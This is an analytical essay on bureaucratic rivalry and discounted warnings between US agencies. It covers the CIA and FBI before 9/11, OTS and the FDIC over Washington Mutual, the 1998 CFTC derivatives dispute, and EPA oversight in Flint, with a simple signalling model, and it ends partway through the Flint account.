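"Mary", an FBI analyst on loan to the CIA, finally connected the information. John had asked her to go through the Kuala Lumpur files in her free time. She began on July 24 and found the visa that day, but did not find the cable about Los Angeles until August 21. The next day, the immigration service told her and Jane that al-Mihdhar was back in the country. Both men's names went on the watchlist on August 24.

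Jane asked the FBI's New York office on August 28 to find al-Mihdhar. She wrote that she wanted the search to start as soon as possible, but labelled the request "routine", which gave the office 30 days. The office assigned one agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. He checked local records and the hotel named on al-Mihdhar's entry form, and on September 11 he asked the Los Angeles office for help.

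The commission thought a larger and different search might have found the two men, who had used their real names, although investigators would also have needed luck. The FBI could then have detained them for immigration violations or as witnesses in the *Cole* case.

### Who should have heard about the visa

Rivalry, legal rules and routine could each have kept the FBI uninformed. They differ over who else should have known, and when.

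| Explanation | Who would have heard about the visa, and when | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry between the CIA and the FBI | Agencies that did not compete with the CIA would have heard in January 2000, and the FBI late or never | The State Department's watchlist did not get al-Mihdhar's name until August 2001 either |
| The "wall" between intelligence and criminal work | FBI intelligence staff would have heard in January 2000, but criminal investigators would not | FBI headquarters' intelligence staff did not hear for 19 months |
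| Routine and overload | Anyone covered by a standing procedure would have heard promptly, and everyone else when somebody had time to look | An FBI agent had a cable ready to send, and a CIA officer stopped him |

### The case for rivalry

The political scientist Amy Zegart argues that clashes of interest between agencies, organisational culture and a fragmented federal government all contributed to the intelligence failures before the attacks. Foley (2016), in *Why inter-agency operations break down*, treats her work as a leading version of the bureaucratic politics argument.

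The desk officer's order is the strongest evidence for rivalry in al-Mihdhar's case. The FBI's own agent wanted to send the cable, and the investigators identified no law that prevented it. Dave's silence in New York is also consistent with hoarding information for the CIA's benefit. But neither he nor the desk officer is on record as wanting to keep the FBI out. She may have believed that the documents had gone by another route, as her second cable stated, or she may have written that cable to cover herself.

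If the CIA had withheld the lead to get the credit, it should have followed the lead up and could have shared it with agencies that were not competing for the case. It did neither. George Tenet, the CIA's director, told Congress in 2002 that in January 2000 the agency had "the level of detail needed to watchlist" al-Mihdhar, according to Creators' *Too Little, Too Late*. The CIA also did not check the NSA's databases, although the 9/11 Commission found that a search there could quickly have supplied al-Hazmi's full name. This weakens the case for rivalry but does not rule it out, because an officer who wanted to exclude the FBI would also have had a reason to avoid the watchlist. If a border inspector had stopped al-Mihdhar because he was on the watchlist, the FBI would probably have become involved.

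The failure to tell the FBI about Khallad in January 2001 looks even less like rivalry. The source who identified him spoke almost no English, and the FBI agent at the interviews did not understand the source's languages. The CIA officer, a friend of the agent, usually did not translate because time was short. The agent received the reports the CIA circulated to other agencies, but the identification of Khallad appeared only in internal CIA cables. The 9/11 Commission used the episode to show how gaps can arise "even when there is mutual goodwill".

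The CIA helped the FBI with another case in August 2001, when FBI agents in Minneapolis were investigating Zacarias Moussaoui, a French flight student whom the immigration service had arrested. The CIA cabled London and Paris, describing him as a possible "suicide hijacker". Tenet heard about Moussaoui on August 23 but did not raise the case with the White House or the FBI, because he saw it as the FBI's. He was respecting the FBI's turf, perhaps too much, whereas a rival might have tried to take over the case.

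### The wall and how staff misread it

"The wall" was the usual name for the restrictions that separated the FBI's intelligence investigations from its criminal ones. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows a special court to approve searches and wiretaps of a foreign power's agents without the evidence of a crime that an ordinary warrant requires. To keep prosecutors from using these powers to get around the ordinary rules, courts and the Justice Department came to insist that gathering intelligence be the primary purpose of any such search or wiretap. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General traced how the restrictions then grew to include procedures issued in 1995 and new requirements from the surveillance court, which had become concerned about errors in the FBI's applications.

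The wall is a poor explanation for what happened in January 2000, because it did not prevent the CIA from telling the FBI about a visa in a passport photocopied abroad. It better explains the summer of 2001. In New York, Jane withheld NSA reports that carried a warning not to share them with criminal investigators without permission from a Justice Department office. The reports linked al-Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East. The 9/11 Commission thought the agents would have recognised the facility from an earlier case and become very interested in him.

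In August, the wall also kept one of the *Cole* agents out of the search for al-Mihdhar. The agent had read the search request and wanted to join, but Jane told him that he could not, because he was a criminal investigator, and that he had to destroy his copy. He asked her to consult the FBI's national security lawyers, and she reported that they agreed with her. He replied angrily that "someday someone will die" and that the public would not understand.

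Jane was wrong about the rules. The agent could have looked for al-Mihdhar under the existing *Cole* investigation, and the NSA had already approved sharing its information with him. The mistake kept some of the FBI's most knowledgeable investigators out of the search. It was also easy to make. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General found that the headquarters staff it interviewed were generally unfamiliar with the 1995 procedures.

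Officials can use a legal rule as cover for rivalry, but there is little sign that Jane did. She and the *Cole* agent both worked for the FBI, she wanted al-Mihdhar found, and she asked for a legal opinion when the agent challenged her.

The FBI's dealings with the White House are harder to interpret. Officials at the National Security Council, which advises the president, complained that the FBI gave them no information before the terrorism alert at the end of 1999, supposedly for reasons of propriety. The 9/11 Commission noted that the grand jury secrecy rule covered only information presented to a grand jury. An exaggerated secrecy rule also protects an agency's autonomy, so the FBI may have had little incentive to correct the misunderstanding.

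### Routine and overload

John told the 9/11 Commission that the CIA played a "zone defense" while the FBI played "man-to-man". CIA desk officers watched a region or a problem but did not follow one suspect from beginning to end, as an FBI agent would. When al-Mihdhar disappeared in Bangkok, the desk officer moved on to other work. When the cable about Los Angeles arrived in March 2000, that officer was no longer responsible for following it up.

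Staff on loan between the agencies might have filled the gap, but nobody had defined their duties. CIA employees believed that at least one of the FBI staff at the CIA's Counterterrorist Center was there to make sure information reached the FBI. The FBI staff did not think this was their job and did not search CIA cables for information to pass on. The two agencies had no written agreement about these duties, and the FBI assessed its staff on their FBI work, not on what they did at the CIA. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General identified this arrangement as one of the main obstacles to sharing information.

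Many of the people involved were also overworked. Tenet described the alert around the start of 2000 as probably the most difficult operating environment the CIA had ever faced. The FBI's international terrorism section worked from one crisis to the next, and in New York a squad of up to 25 people shared one secure telephone. These conditions help explain why Mary did such important research in her spare time.

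Overload is less convincing as an explanation for ignoring al-Mihdhar in the first place. The commission's *Staff Statement 2* described the sources behind the lead as among the very best on al-Qaeda at the time. The desk officer also stopped a colleague from sending a cable and then wrote another, which took more effort than letting the first one go. Overload would more easily explain forgetting to send a cable.

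Routine therefore accounts for most of the 19 months, including the ignored cable in March 2000 and the photograph of Khallad. The best-informed agents could not join the search at the end because officials misread the "wall", the rules separating intelligence from criminal investigations. Rivalry may explain the CIA officer's order in January 2000, when the trail was fresh. The inspector general did not list rivalry among the causes of the FBI's missed opportunities, but he was examining the FBI's failures, not the CIA officer's motives.

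### Foley's comparison with Britain

Frank Foley interviewed security officials in the United States and Britain to find out why American agencies still had damaging turf battles after 2001. He argued that turf wars had been rare in Britain even though agencies in both countries probably want to expand their activities to a similar degree, so the desire for turf alone could not explain the difference. He attributed it to political institutions and the routines that agencies develop within them.

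In a summary of his research for Good Authority (2016), Foley explained that congressional committees divide up missions such as counterterrorism so that they and the agencies they oversee all have a part. American agencies then negotiate over the overlaps, often through personal contacts. The British government gives a few agencies distinct tasks and formal ways to work together. Officers at MI5, the domestic intelligence service, can assign work to police as well as to their own colleagues, and a joint group decides when to make arrests.

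Foley uses the case of Nidal Hasan to show how informal sharing breaks down. The FBI investigated Hasan, an army major, in 2008 and 2009 for his emails to a known inciter of terrorism. The FBI usually told the Pentagon informally when it investigated Pentagon employees, but this time it did not contact the Pentagon's counterintelligence officials. Hasan killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in November 2009.

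The comparison is good evidence that turf wars are not inevitable, but it involves only two countries, which differ in many other ways. Davies, in *Intelligence and the Machinery of Government*, emphasises that no British intelligence agency has ever been able to do all its work alone. MI5, for example, relies on intercepted communications from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. British agencies might therefore cooperate because they need one another, whatever their formal routines. Foley's evidence on turf wars also comes from after 2001, so it can only suggest what happened inside the CIA in January 2000.

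Routines may themselves reflect how agencies settled earlier disputes over turf. When Congress created the CIA in 1947, it gave the agency no police powers or internal-security role, which left that work largely to the FBI. An analyst who later followed this division of labour could withhold information without feeling any rivalry. Dave's belief that he could not answer FBI questions may be an example, although a rule like that also protects secret sources.

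British history offers some support for this reply. Communist countries' embassies in London were within MI5's territory but were legally foreign soil, which gave MI6, the foreign intelligence service, a claim to them too. According to Davies, the two services began running joint sections in 1966 instead of deciding whose claim was better. This cooperative routine was a way to settle a question of turf. Foley's account of congressional committees also lends the reply some support, because the committees' interest in keeping a share of counterterrorism helps create the overlaps.

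If this reply is correct, Foley's comparison shows when the desire for turf does harm, but does not show that it is unimportant. This affects what reformers should expect, because people may give up a habit once they learn it is dangerous, but an agency that benefits from an old settlement has a reason to defend it.

### Sharing since 2001

When Congress created the post of director of national intelligence in 2004, it also wrote into law a National Counterterrorism Center where staff from the CIA, the FBI and other agencies work together. Foley thought the centre had introduced some useful formal procedures but had not ended turf wars or the reliance on personal contacts.

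The inspectors general of the Intelligence Community, DHS and the Justice Department examined the results in their *Review of Domestic Sharing of Counterterrorism Information* (2017). Their teams interviewed more than 450 people and concluded that federal, state and local agencies were committed to sharing information. But they found that agencies needed to update their agreements and understand one another's roles better, especially when the FBI and the immigration enforcement agency worked on the same investigation. They made 23 recommendations.

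According to Law360's *Intel Watchdogs Find In-Fighting, Stretched Resources*, the inspectors told agencies to stop fighting turf wars, but their own summary is milder and mostly describes unclear roles, weak coordination and staffing problems. Some agencies were not making full use of the arrangements they already had. The FBI leads joint terrorism task forces around the country, and senior officials from other agencies sit on their executive boards. The Washington Times reported that 39 per cent of the 133 agencies on the boards the inspectors reviewed missed more than half of the meetings.

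## Why an agency may disbelieve a rival's warning

An agency may reasonably discount warnings from a rival that gains money or standing from alarm, since such a rival may raise alarms too often. It may also reject a warning out of self-interest, because accepting it would concede jurisdiction to the rival, expose an earlier mistake or cost it money. In either case, officials usually say the evidence is weak, so an investigator has to look at what they do when the evidence gets stronger.

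### The same facts from two senders

Suppose the Pipeline Regulator's engineers think 5 per cent of new seal designs are dangerous. Closing the pipelines that use a new design would cost 20 million, and would prevent 100 million in damage if the design is dangerous. Closure is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of danger is above 20 per cent.

A university with no stake in pipelines tests new seal designs. It catches 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the safe ones. Out of 2,000 designs, 100 are dangerous and 1,900 are safe, so it issues 90 correct warnings and 190 false ones. When it warns about a seal, the chance that the seal is dangerous is 90/280, or about 32 per cent, and the Regulator should close the pipelines.

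The Materials Institute runs the same tests, but the Regulator thinks the Institute is looking for reasons to ask for more money. The engineers expect the Institute to issue warnings for 95 per cent of dangerous seals and 50 per cent of safe ones. With 100 dangerous seals and 1,900 safe ones, that makes 95 correct warnings and 950 false ones, so a warning from the Institute raises the chance of danger only to 95/1,045, or about 9 per cent. The Regulator should therefore leave the pipelines open, even if the Institute's letter contains the same words and figures as the university's.

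The Institute's warnings carry less weight only because of its tendency to raise false alarms, since it misses fewer dangerous seals than the university. Its warnings would be worth acting on if the Regulator thought it raised false alarms about no more than 20 per cent of safe seals. The Regulator could also be wrong about the false alarm rate. If the true figure were 10 per cent, an Institute warning would mean a 33 per cent chance of danger, and the Regulator would be leaving open pipelines that it ought to close. An agency's decision to discount a warning is therefore only as reasonable as its evidence about the sender's record.

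### Advice from an interested party

The example takes the Institute's rate of false alarms as given. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel asked what a sender with an interest in the outcome would choose to report, and what a recipient who knew of that interest would believe. They found that the sender divides the possibilities into ranges and reports only which range the truth falls in.

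A simple version of their model shows why. The danger from a seal is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The Regulator wants its response to match the danger, while the Institute always wants a response 0.1 higher. If the Regulator took exact reports at face value, the Institute would add 0.1 to each. The Regulator would learn to subtract 0.1, the Institute would then add more, and exact figures would soon be meaningless.

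Two vague messages, "minor" and "serious", can still be believable. Suppose the Institute calls a danger serious when it is above some value *x*.

- On hearing "minor", the Regulator responds with the average of that range, *x*/2. On hearing "serious", it responds with (1 + *x*)/2.
- At the boundary, the Institute must be indifferent between the two messages, so the response it wants, *x* + 0.1, must lie halfway between the Regulator's two responses, at *x*/2 + 1/4.
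- Solving *x* + 0.1 = *x*/2 + 1/4 gives *x* = 0.3.

"Minor" therefore covers dangers from 0 to 0.3, and "serious" covers everything from 0.3 to 1, so the Institute's reassurances are more precise than its alarms. The Regulator responds to every serious warning at 0.65, which is too much for a danger of 0.35 and too little for one of 0.95. An agency known to favour alarm will have particular trouble conveying that a danger is extreme.

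With a bias of *b* instead of 0.1, the boundary is at 0.5 − 2*b*. It reaches zero when *b* is 0.25, and at that bias or above, the Regulator learns nothing from the Institute's messages. With a bias below 1/12, the Institute could use three believable categories, and even smaller biases allow more. *Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, explains that a sender and recipient with the same interests can communicate everything, while messages between complete opponents are worthless.

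The model applies to messages that the sender loses nothing by sending and the recipient cannot check. Agencies can often offer evidence that others can check. The Institute could send the Regulator the cracked seals, or let the Regulator's engineers watch the test. A sender who expects to be discounted has a reason to offer such evidence, and a recipient who honestly doubts the sender has a reason to want it.

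### Does confirmation change the recipient's mind?

Suppose the Institute warns about a seal and the Regulator then asks the university to test its own samples. If the two bodies' errors are unrelated, the chance of danger changes as follows.

| Evidence about the seal | Chance that it is dangerous |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| The Institute warns | 9% |
| The Institute warns and the university's tests agree | 47% |
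| The Institute warns and the university's tests find nothing | 1% |

A Regulator that doubted only the Institute's honesty should now close the pipelines. But suppose its leaders also expect closure to strengthen the Institute's claim to a say in pipeline safety, and they dislike this as much as losing 40 million. They will then close the pipelines only if the chance of danger is above 60 per cent, and the university's results will not persuade them. They may not realise that they are demanding stronger evidence, because people easily find flaws in evidence they would rather not accept.

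The test can miss a weaker motive. If the leaders valued the loss of turf at 10 million, they would act above 30 per cent, and the confirmed warning would be enough. The Regulator may also change its mind because the university's involvement lets it act without giving the Institute any credit. A refusal to act on good confirmation is therefore more informative than a change of mind, although the recipient may still have honest doubts about something the confirmation did not cover, such as the cost of acting. Preventing a check is harder to excuse, since a cheap check would help the recipient whether the warning was right or wrong.

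### Washington Mutual and its two regulators

Washington Mutual was a savings bank, or thrift, in Seattle with more than $300 billion in assets. In 2005 it moved from ordinary fixed-rate mortgages to riskier loans, many of them to borrowers whose income it did not verify. The housing market collapsed in 2007, and the bank began to lose billions of dollars. Its regulator closed it on September 25, 2008, in what was the largest American bank failure up to then.

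The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) regulated Washington Mutual. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which pays depositors when a bank fails, monitored the risk to its insurance fund. It estimated that liquidating Washington Mutual would cost about $41.5 billion, enough to empty the fund. The main evidence on how the two agencies dealt with each other comes from *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010), by the Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General, and *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), by a Senate subcommittee.

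OTS had a financial reason to keep Washington Mutual open and content. It got most of its funding from fees on the thrifts it regulated, and Washington Mutual paid between 12 and 15 per cent of those fees from 2003 to 2008. Total fees in 2008 were $267.3 million, so the bank's share would have been roughly $32 million to $40 million. In a 2007 email, the OTS director, John Reich, called the bank's chief executive "my largest constituent assetwise".

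OTS graded the bank on the standard scale for American banks, from 1 (sound) to 5 (the greatest concern). The FDIC accepted or disputed that grade, and also kept an internal rating of the risk to its fund, from A (low) to E (serious).

| Date | OTS rating | FDIC's internal rating |
|---|---|---|
| January 2004 | 2 | B |
| July 2004 to March 2007 | 2 | B/C |
| June to December 2007 | 2 | C |
| March 2008 | 3 | D |
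| June 2008 | 3 | E |
| September 18, 2008 | 4 | E |

The internal rating in the table was forward-looking, while the standard one in practice described the bank's present condition. The FDIC told the inspectors general that it had thought a standard rating of 2 was right until 2008, because the risky loans had not yet produced losses. The two agencies agreed on that rating until then, so the table does not show OTS ignoring the FDIC for four years, and rivalry cannot explain why OTS kept the rating at 2 before 2008.

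### Desks, databases and loan files

The OTS and the FDIC had disagreed much earlier over what the FDIC could see. For years the OTS had let FDIC examiners join its examinations of Washington Mutual. In January 2006, a senior OTS official told colleagues, "Absolutely no FDIC participation on any OTS 1 and 2 rated exams." The official made a temporary exception for Washington Mutual.

That summer the bank moved to a new headquarters, and OTS gave the FDIC's examiners no desks there. OTS also cut off their access to the database of bank documents that examiners used. The FDIC did not get either back until November. In August the FDIC asked to join the next examination, which would look at high-risk lending. OTS refused on September 1, saying the FDIC had not shown a "regulatory need". After the FDIC took the matter to Washington, OTS agreed on November 10 to let the FDIC's one full-time examiner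 at the bank work on site, but it did not let the FDIC take part in the examination.

In 2007 OTS allowed more FDIC staff into the bank but would not let them read the home loan files. The FDIC wanted to see the files because it was worried about the bank's lending standards and doubted that OTS had reviewed them thoroughly.

A 2002 agreement between the banking regulators supported OTS. Under it, the FDIC could examine another agency's bank if the bank had a rating of 3 or worse, was short of capital or was clearly deteriorating. The FDIC was also supposed to rely on the main regulator's work where possible, to spare banks from duplicate inspections. The FDIC had also lost a role of its own in 2005, when a smaller bank it supervised merged into Washington Mutual. The inspectors general faulted the agreement itself. They called its logic circular because the FDIC had to show that a bank was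 risky before it could get the information that would show whether the bank was risky.

The rule does not explain the timing, though. It was four years old when OTS began to apply it strictly, and OTS had previously allowed joint examinations whatever the bank's rating. In April 2007, the FDIC asked whether its staff could join OTS examiners the next time they checked loan files against new guidance on risky mortgages. OTS refused. A wish to avoid duplication does not explain the refusal, because OTS examiners would have been reviewing the same files at the time. Officials from both agencies later told Senate investigators that some senior people at OTS did not want to share the supervision of thrifts.

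OTS may have wanted to keep out other agencies besides the FDIC. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010), the record of a hearing held before the final report, lists a June 2008 letter from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to the letter, the bank's lawyer had told the SEC that OTS had instructed the bank not to hand over documents about its review of property appraisals. If the lawyer was right, OTS was guarding its autonomy against outsiders in general.

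### The argument over a rating of 4

The FDIC did send OTS a clear warning on July 21, 2008, writing that the bank would keep deteriorating without prompt action and should raise another $5 billion in capital. Scott Polakoff, a senior OTS official, called the letter "inappropriate and disingenuous" in an email and complained that the FDIC had confused its role as insurer with that of the main regulator. On August 1 the FDIC proposed a rating of 4, which means unsafe practices. Reich replied that this would be "a rating resulting from fear" and suggested that FDIC staff in San Francisco were under pressure from Washington. Five days later, when the FDIC's chairman, Sheila Bair, wanted to discuss finding a buyer in case the bank failed, he told her that the FDIC was behaving like "some sort of super-regulator".

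These replies are a clear example of discounting, because they concern the sender's motives and role more than the bank's loans. Some of this discounting was reasonable. An insurer loses more the longer a failing bank stays open, so it has an interest in early action, much as the Institute has an interest in alarm. William Isaac, a former FDIC chairman, said at the time that OTS wanted to rehabilitate the bank, while the FDIC wanted its problems resolved before it lost more of its value. The $5 billion figure also came from a new model the FDIC had developed in 2007, and OTS thought the model's assumptions were faulty. The bank's parent company had just put in another $2 billion, and the bank still met the legal definition of "well-capitalized" on the day it closed.

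OTS accepted the rating of 4 on September 18. According to American Banker's *Bair testifies on OTS FDIC infighting over Wamu capital levels*, FDIC officials found the change "puzzling". OTS seems to have changed its mind because of the run on the bank, not the FDIC's argument. The investment bank Lehman Brothers had collapsed on September 15, and depositors withdrew $16.7 billion from Washington Mutual over the next eight days. Of the six component grades behind the overall rating, OTS changed only the one for liquidity, the bank's ability to find cash, which went from 3 to 4 between June 30 and September 18. It left the grade for capital, the subject of the FDIC's warning, at 3.

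Reich still held this view in 2010. The Los Angeles Times' *WaMu failed because of run on bank, former regulatory chief says* reports his testimony that the bank failed because events elsewhere had destroyed public confidence. The inspectors general blamed the bank's risky lending and poor controls, and thought loan losses would eventually have used up its capital even without a run. A senior FDIC official connected the two explanations, saying that a bank with good loans can borrow against them or sell them when depositors leave, but Washington Mutual could not.

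### What OTS's own examiners had found

OTS knew from its own examiners, not just from the FDIC, that the bank's lending was poor. Between 2003 and 2008 they sent the bank 193 memoranda containing 545 findings. They classed 67 of these as "criticisms", the most serious kind. A 2004 OTS examination report cited critical errors in up to 57.3 per cent of the loans in some samples. The inspectors general found it "difficult to understand" how OTS could keep rating the bank a 2.

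Confirmation from inside OTS therefore did not change its leaders' minds. This fits motivated discounting but counts against rivalry as the motive, because leaders who were only reluctant to defer to the FDIC should have acted when their own staff reported the same weaknesses. They took no safety and soundness enforcement action until 2008, and even then they relied on informal agreements. The bank's own staff drafted the first agreement that March, and an OTS regional director approved it over the concerns of two colleagues.

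Fee income better explains this leniency, because it would make OTS reluctant to act on bad news about the bank no matter who reported it. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Senate Investigations Subcommittee Releases Levin-Coburn Report On the Financial Crisis* (2011), a summary of the final report, attributes the agency's failures to protecting both its "constituent" and its own turf. Yet OTS was slow with smaller thrifts too. After reviewing other failures, the Treasury's inspector general had already told OTS to take formal action sooner and make sure high ratings were justified. Other regulators had similarly found weaknesses at several large financial institutions before the crisis but did not act forcefully while those institutions looked strong, according to 2009 GAO testimony in the hearing record. An honest but mistaken belief that profitable banks are safe could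 explain much of this, including the FDIC's own acceptance of the 2 rating.

Rivalry is most convincing as an explanation for the restrictions on access. OTS blocked an independent check on the loans that brought the bank down, and its stated reasons do not fit what it did. At the Senate hearing, Senator Carl Levin suggested to Reich that the dispute was about "turf, in a word". Reich answered that OTS had the statutory responsibility. He had been the FDIC's vice chairman before he ran OTS, and he told Levin that he understood the insurer's needs because "I have been there". Like the hypothetical Institute director who moves to the Regulator, Reich had changed agencies, and he defended the one he had moved to. One case is far too little evidence to revive the strong claim that jobs determine opinions.

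It is unclear how much harm the quarrel did. OTS's resistance may have delayed a sale in the summer of 2008, when Bair said the bank "could have sold themselves in July if they had tried". But she also testified that JPMorgan Chase had offered $7 billion for the bank early that year, and the managers turned it down because they preferred to raise capital and stay independent. JPMorgan eventually bought the bank from the FDIC for $1.89 billion, and the insurance fund lost nothing.

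The FDIC could also have taken enforcement action itself, but it would normally have had to give OTS 60 days to respond and then win a vote of its own board, on which the OTS director sat. A senior FDIC official told the subcommittee that the agency had never used this power against a bank, because other regulators would see it as "an act of war".

### The 1998 dispute over derivatives

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. Some trade on exchanges. Others, called over-the-counter derivatives, are private agreements, and by the 1990s banks and companies were using them on a vast scale. In a swap, one common type, one party might pay the other a fixed interest rate and receive a variable one.

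On May 7, 1998, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures exchanges, issued *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998), a list of questions for public comment on whether it should change its rules for this private market. Such a document, called a "concept release", changes no rule. The same day, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve Chairman Alan Greenspan and SEC Chairman Arthur Levitt said in a joint statement that they had "grave concerns" about the release and seriously questioned whether the CFTC had jurisdiction over the market.

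The officials issued their joint rebuttal within hours, but they already knew the argument. *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives*, an article by the government watchdog POGO, uses released documents to describe an April meeting at which officials had discussed the plan. The speed of the joint statement is therefore weak evidence of how carefully they had considered the question.

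Their main argument, a serious one, was about legal certainty. American law generally required futures contracts to trade on a regulated exchange, so a court might refuse to enforce a private contract that turned out to be a future. Nobody had settled whether swaps were futures, and since 1993 the market had relied on a CFTC exemption that avoided the question. The SEC told Congress in 1998 that the CFTC could impose conditions on swaps only if it concluded they were futures or commodity options. Any swap that did not meet the conditions would then be open to challenge.

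Suppose a bank has a swap with an airline and an opposite one with an oil company, so that its gains on one cancel its losses on the other. Prices move, and the airline owes the bank $50 million while the bank owes the oil company the same amount. If the airline persuades a court that its swap was an illegal futures contract, the bank must find $50 million elsewhere or make the same argument against the oil company. The losing side of every such contract would have a reason to go to court, and a few successful cases could spread losses through the whole market. On this view, the CFTC was endangering the financial system just by asking questions about its risks, because a litigant could cite those questions as evidence that the regulator itself thought swaps might be futures.

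The CFTC's chair, Brooksley Born, could reply that her agency was only asking questions, and that Congress could protect existing contracts without stopping it from asking. The three objectors instead sent Congress a bill. Born (1998) said in *Testimony of Brooksley Born* that it would have prevented the CFTC from acting in the market. Summers, in *Treasury Deputy Secretary Lawrence H. Summers Testimony Before the Senate Committee*, presented it as an answer to concerns shared by everyone with an interest in the market. Such a bill would protect contracts but also keep the CFTC out of a business dominated by banks and securities firms that other agencies supervised, so it is equally consistent with a sincere fear of lawsuits and a defence of turf.

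Born's warning gained some support that September, when Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with huge derivatives positions, came so close to collapse that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York arranged for its creditors to rescue it. The objectors still disagreed with her. In 1999 a working group of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC unanimously recommended keeping most of these contracts outside the law on futures, and Congress did so in 2000.

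By the test used for the seals, this looks like motivated discounting. But the hedge fund's near-collapse was evidence only that derivatives could endanger the financial system, and the dispute was also about whether swaps were futures. An official could have been alarmed by the near-collapse and still have thought that CFTC rules would make things worse. The release was also hardly a warning, since Born was asking questions about a whole market and not predicting a particular failure. That is easy to forget because the financial crisis of 2008 made her look prescient.

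In 1994 GAO, which had no prospect of regulating the derivatives market itself, urged Congress to put the large dealers under federal supervision. Greenspan opposed new legislation. Since he rejected much the same advice from a neutral source, his opposition to the CFTC in 1998 probably owed more to his views about regulation than to who was asking. The CFTC also gave up its claim after Born left in 1999, when her successor joined the other agencies in recommending that Congress remove most of the market from the CFTC's jurisdiction.

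## Flint: federal and state regulators and the lead warnings

In April 2014 the city of Flint, Michigan, began supplying nearly 100,000 people with drinking water from the Flint River, without treating it to keep lead from leaching out of the pipes. An official at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had identified the problem by June 2015, but the agency did not issue an emergency order until January 2016. Like the FDIC in the Washington Mutual case, the EPA was reluctant to use its reserve power to intervene in another regulator's area of responsibility.

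### Primacy and the emergency power

Under the Safe Drinking Water Act of 1974, the EPA sets national standards, but a state can take over enforcement, an arrangement called primacy, if its rules are at least as strict and it can adequately enforce them. Michigan obtained primacy in 1978, and its regulator during the crisis was the Michigan Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ). The EPA's Region 5 office in Chicago oversaw the programmes of Michigan and five other states. Michigan alone has more than ten thousand public water systems, so Region 5 mostly checked how the state ran its programme and seldom dealt with a city directly, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Defendant United States of America’s Motion to Dismiss* (2018), a court filing defending the EPA.

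The EPA kept two main powers to intervene. Under section 1414 of the Act, if it finds that a water system is breaking the rules, it must notify the state. If the state has not begun suitable enforcement after 30 days, the EPA must issue an order or sue. Section 1431 is for emergencies and has no waiting period. It allows the EPA to order whatever it thinks necessary to protect health, on two conditions:

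- Contamination in the water, or likely to enter it, may present an imminent and substantial danger to health.
- State and local authorities have not acted to protect people.

A state could therefore make an emergency order harder to justify simply by starting to act. In 1991 the EPA tried to prevent this by issuing guidance that told staff to go ahead if the state's action was too weak or too slow. But the guidance gave no examples of adequate action, as the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Management Alert* (2016) noted. The head of each EPA region could issue these orders, as could the EPA's Administrator. The enforcement office at headquarters could do so only in cases that involved several regions or had national significance.

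### The river water and the first warnings

For decades Flint had bought treated water from Detroit, which added orthophosphate, a chemical that coats the inside of pipes. On April 25, 2014, Flint switched to water from the Flint River and added no such chemical. The Michigan Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) approved the change. The city and state were not required to notify the EPA and did not do so.

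The federal Lead and Copper Rule requires water systems that serve more than 50,000 people to control corrosion. MDEQ read the rule as letting Flint test its water for two six-month periods before anyone decided on a treatment. In the first round, 90 percent of the samples contained 6 parts per billion of lead or less. That was well below the federal "action level" of 15, and MDEQ only began the second round, according to Bridge Michigan's *Flint crisis timeline part 2*. But the rule presumes that a system has corrosion under control only if its results are 5 parts per billion or lower, so the first result already meant that Flint needed treatment.

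Region 5 received 87 complaints about Flint's water between May 2014 and January 2016, more than a third of them related to lead, according to Circle of Blue's *In Flint Water Crisis, EPA’s Friendly Relationship With State Regulators Delayed Use*. Regional staff usually responded by checking their databases and calling the state official responsible for the water system, so complaints about water that MDEQ had approved tended to go back to MDEQ.

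LeeAnn Walters, a Flint resident, contacted the EPA in early 2015 about the lead the city had found in her water. MDEQ said the lead came from the plumbing inside her house. Miguel Del Toral, Region 5's regulations manager for drinking water, found that her pipes were plastic. The lead was coming from outside, probably from the pipe connecting the house to the water main.

On February 27, MDEQ told the EPA that Flint had an optimised corrosion control programme. On April 24, it admitted that Flint was not treating the water for corrosion, but said that no treatment was required.

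Del Toral set out his findings in an interim report on June 24. He recommended that the EPA offer Flint technical help, review whether the city and MDEQ were following the lead rule, and check whether the city was counting samples that residents had asked for. By then Region 5 knew of at least four homes with lead above the action level. One Flint home tested at 13,000 parts per billion, according to Grist's *The EPA failed Flint. Now we know exactly how*.

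Del Toral gave the report to Walters, and it soon reached a reporter at the American Civil Liberties Union of Michigan. When Flint's mayor, Dayne Walling, asked for a copy, Region 5's administrator, Susan Hedman, apologised and said that the draft "should not have been released outside the agency". According to Bridge Michigan, she said the EPA would share the findings with the city and MDEQ once its managers had vetted them, and MDEQ would then follow up with the city. Agencies have good reasons to check a draft before it circulates, but Hedman's plan left MDEQ to correct its own failure, which the draft had described.

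On July 9, Walling held a press conference to assure residents that the water was safe. An MDEQ spokesman dismissed Del Toral as a "rogue employee", a label that appears in the headline of The World's *The mom and the EPA ‘rogue employee’ who exposed Flint’s water crisis* (2016). The article's reporter had been trying to interview Del Toral since early July. The EPA would not discuss the report with the press because it was not final.

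### From the memo to the emergency order

Region 5's water director held a conference call with MDEQ's managers on July 21. The two sides still disagreed about the lead rule, and MDEQ asked EPA headquarters for an opinion. Region 5 nevertheless persuaded MDEQ to have Flint treat the water. On August 17, MDEQ told the city to begin as soon as possible, and no later than January 1, 2016.

Marc Edwards, an engineer at Virginia Tech, and his team then tested water from 252 homes and found that a tenth of the samples contained at least 25 parts per billion of lead. They could not concentrate on homes with lead plumbing, as official sampling is supposed to do, so a proper official survey might well have produced a higher figure.

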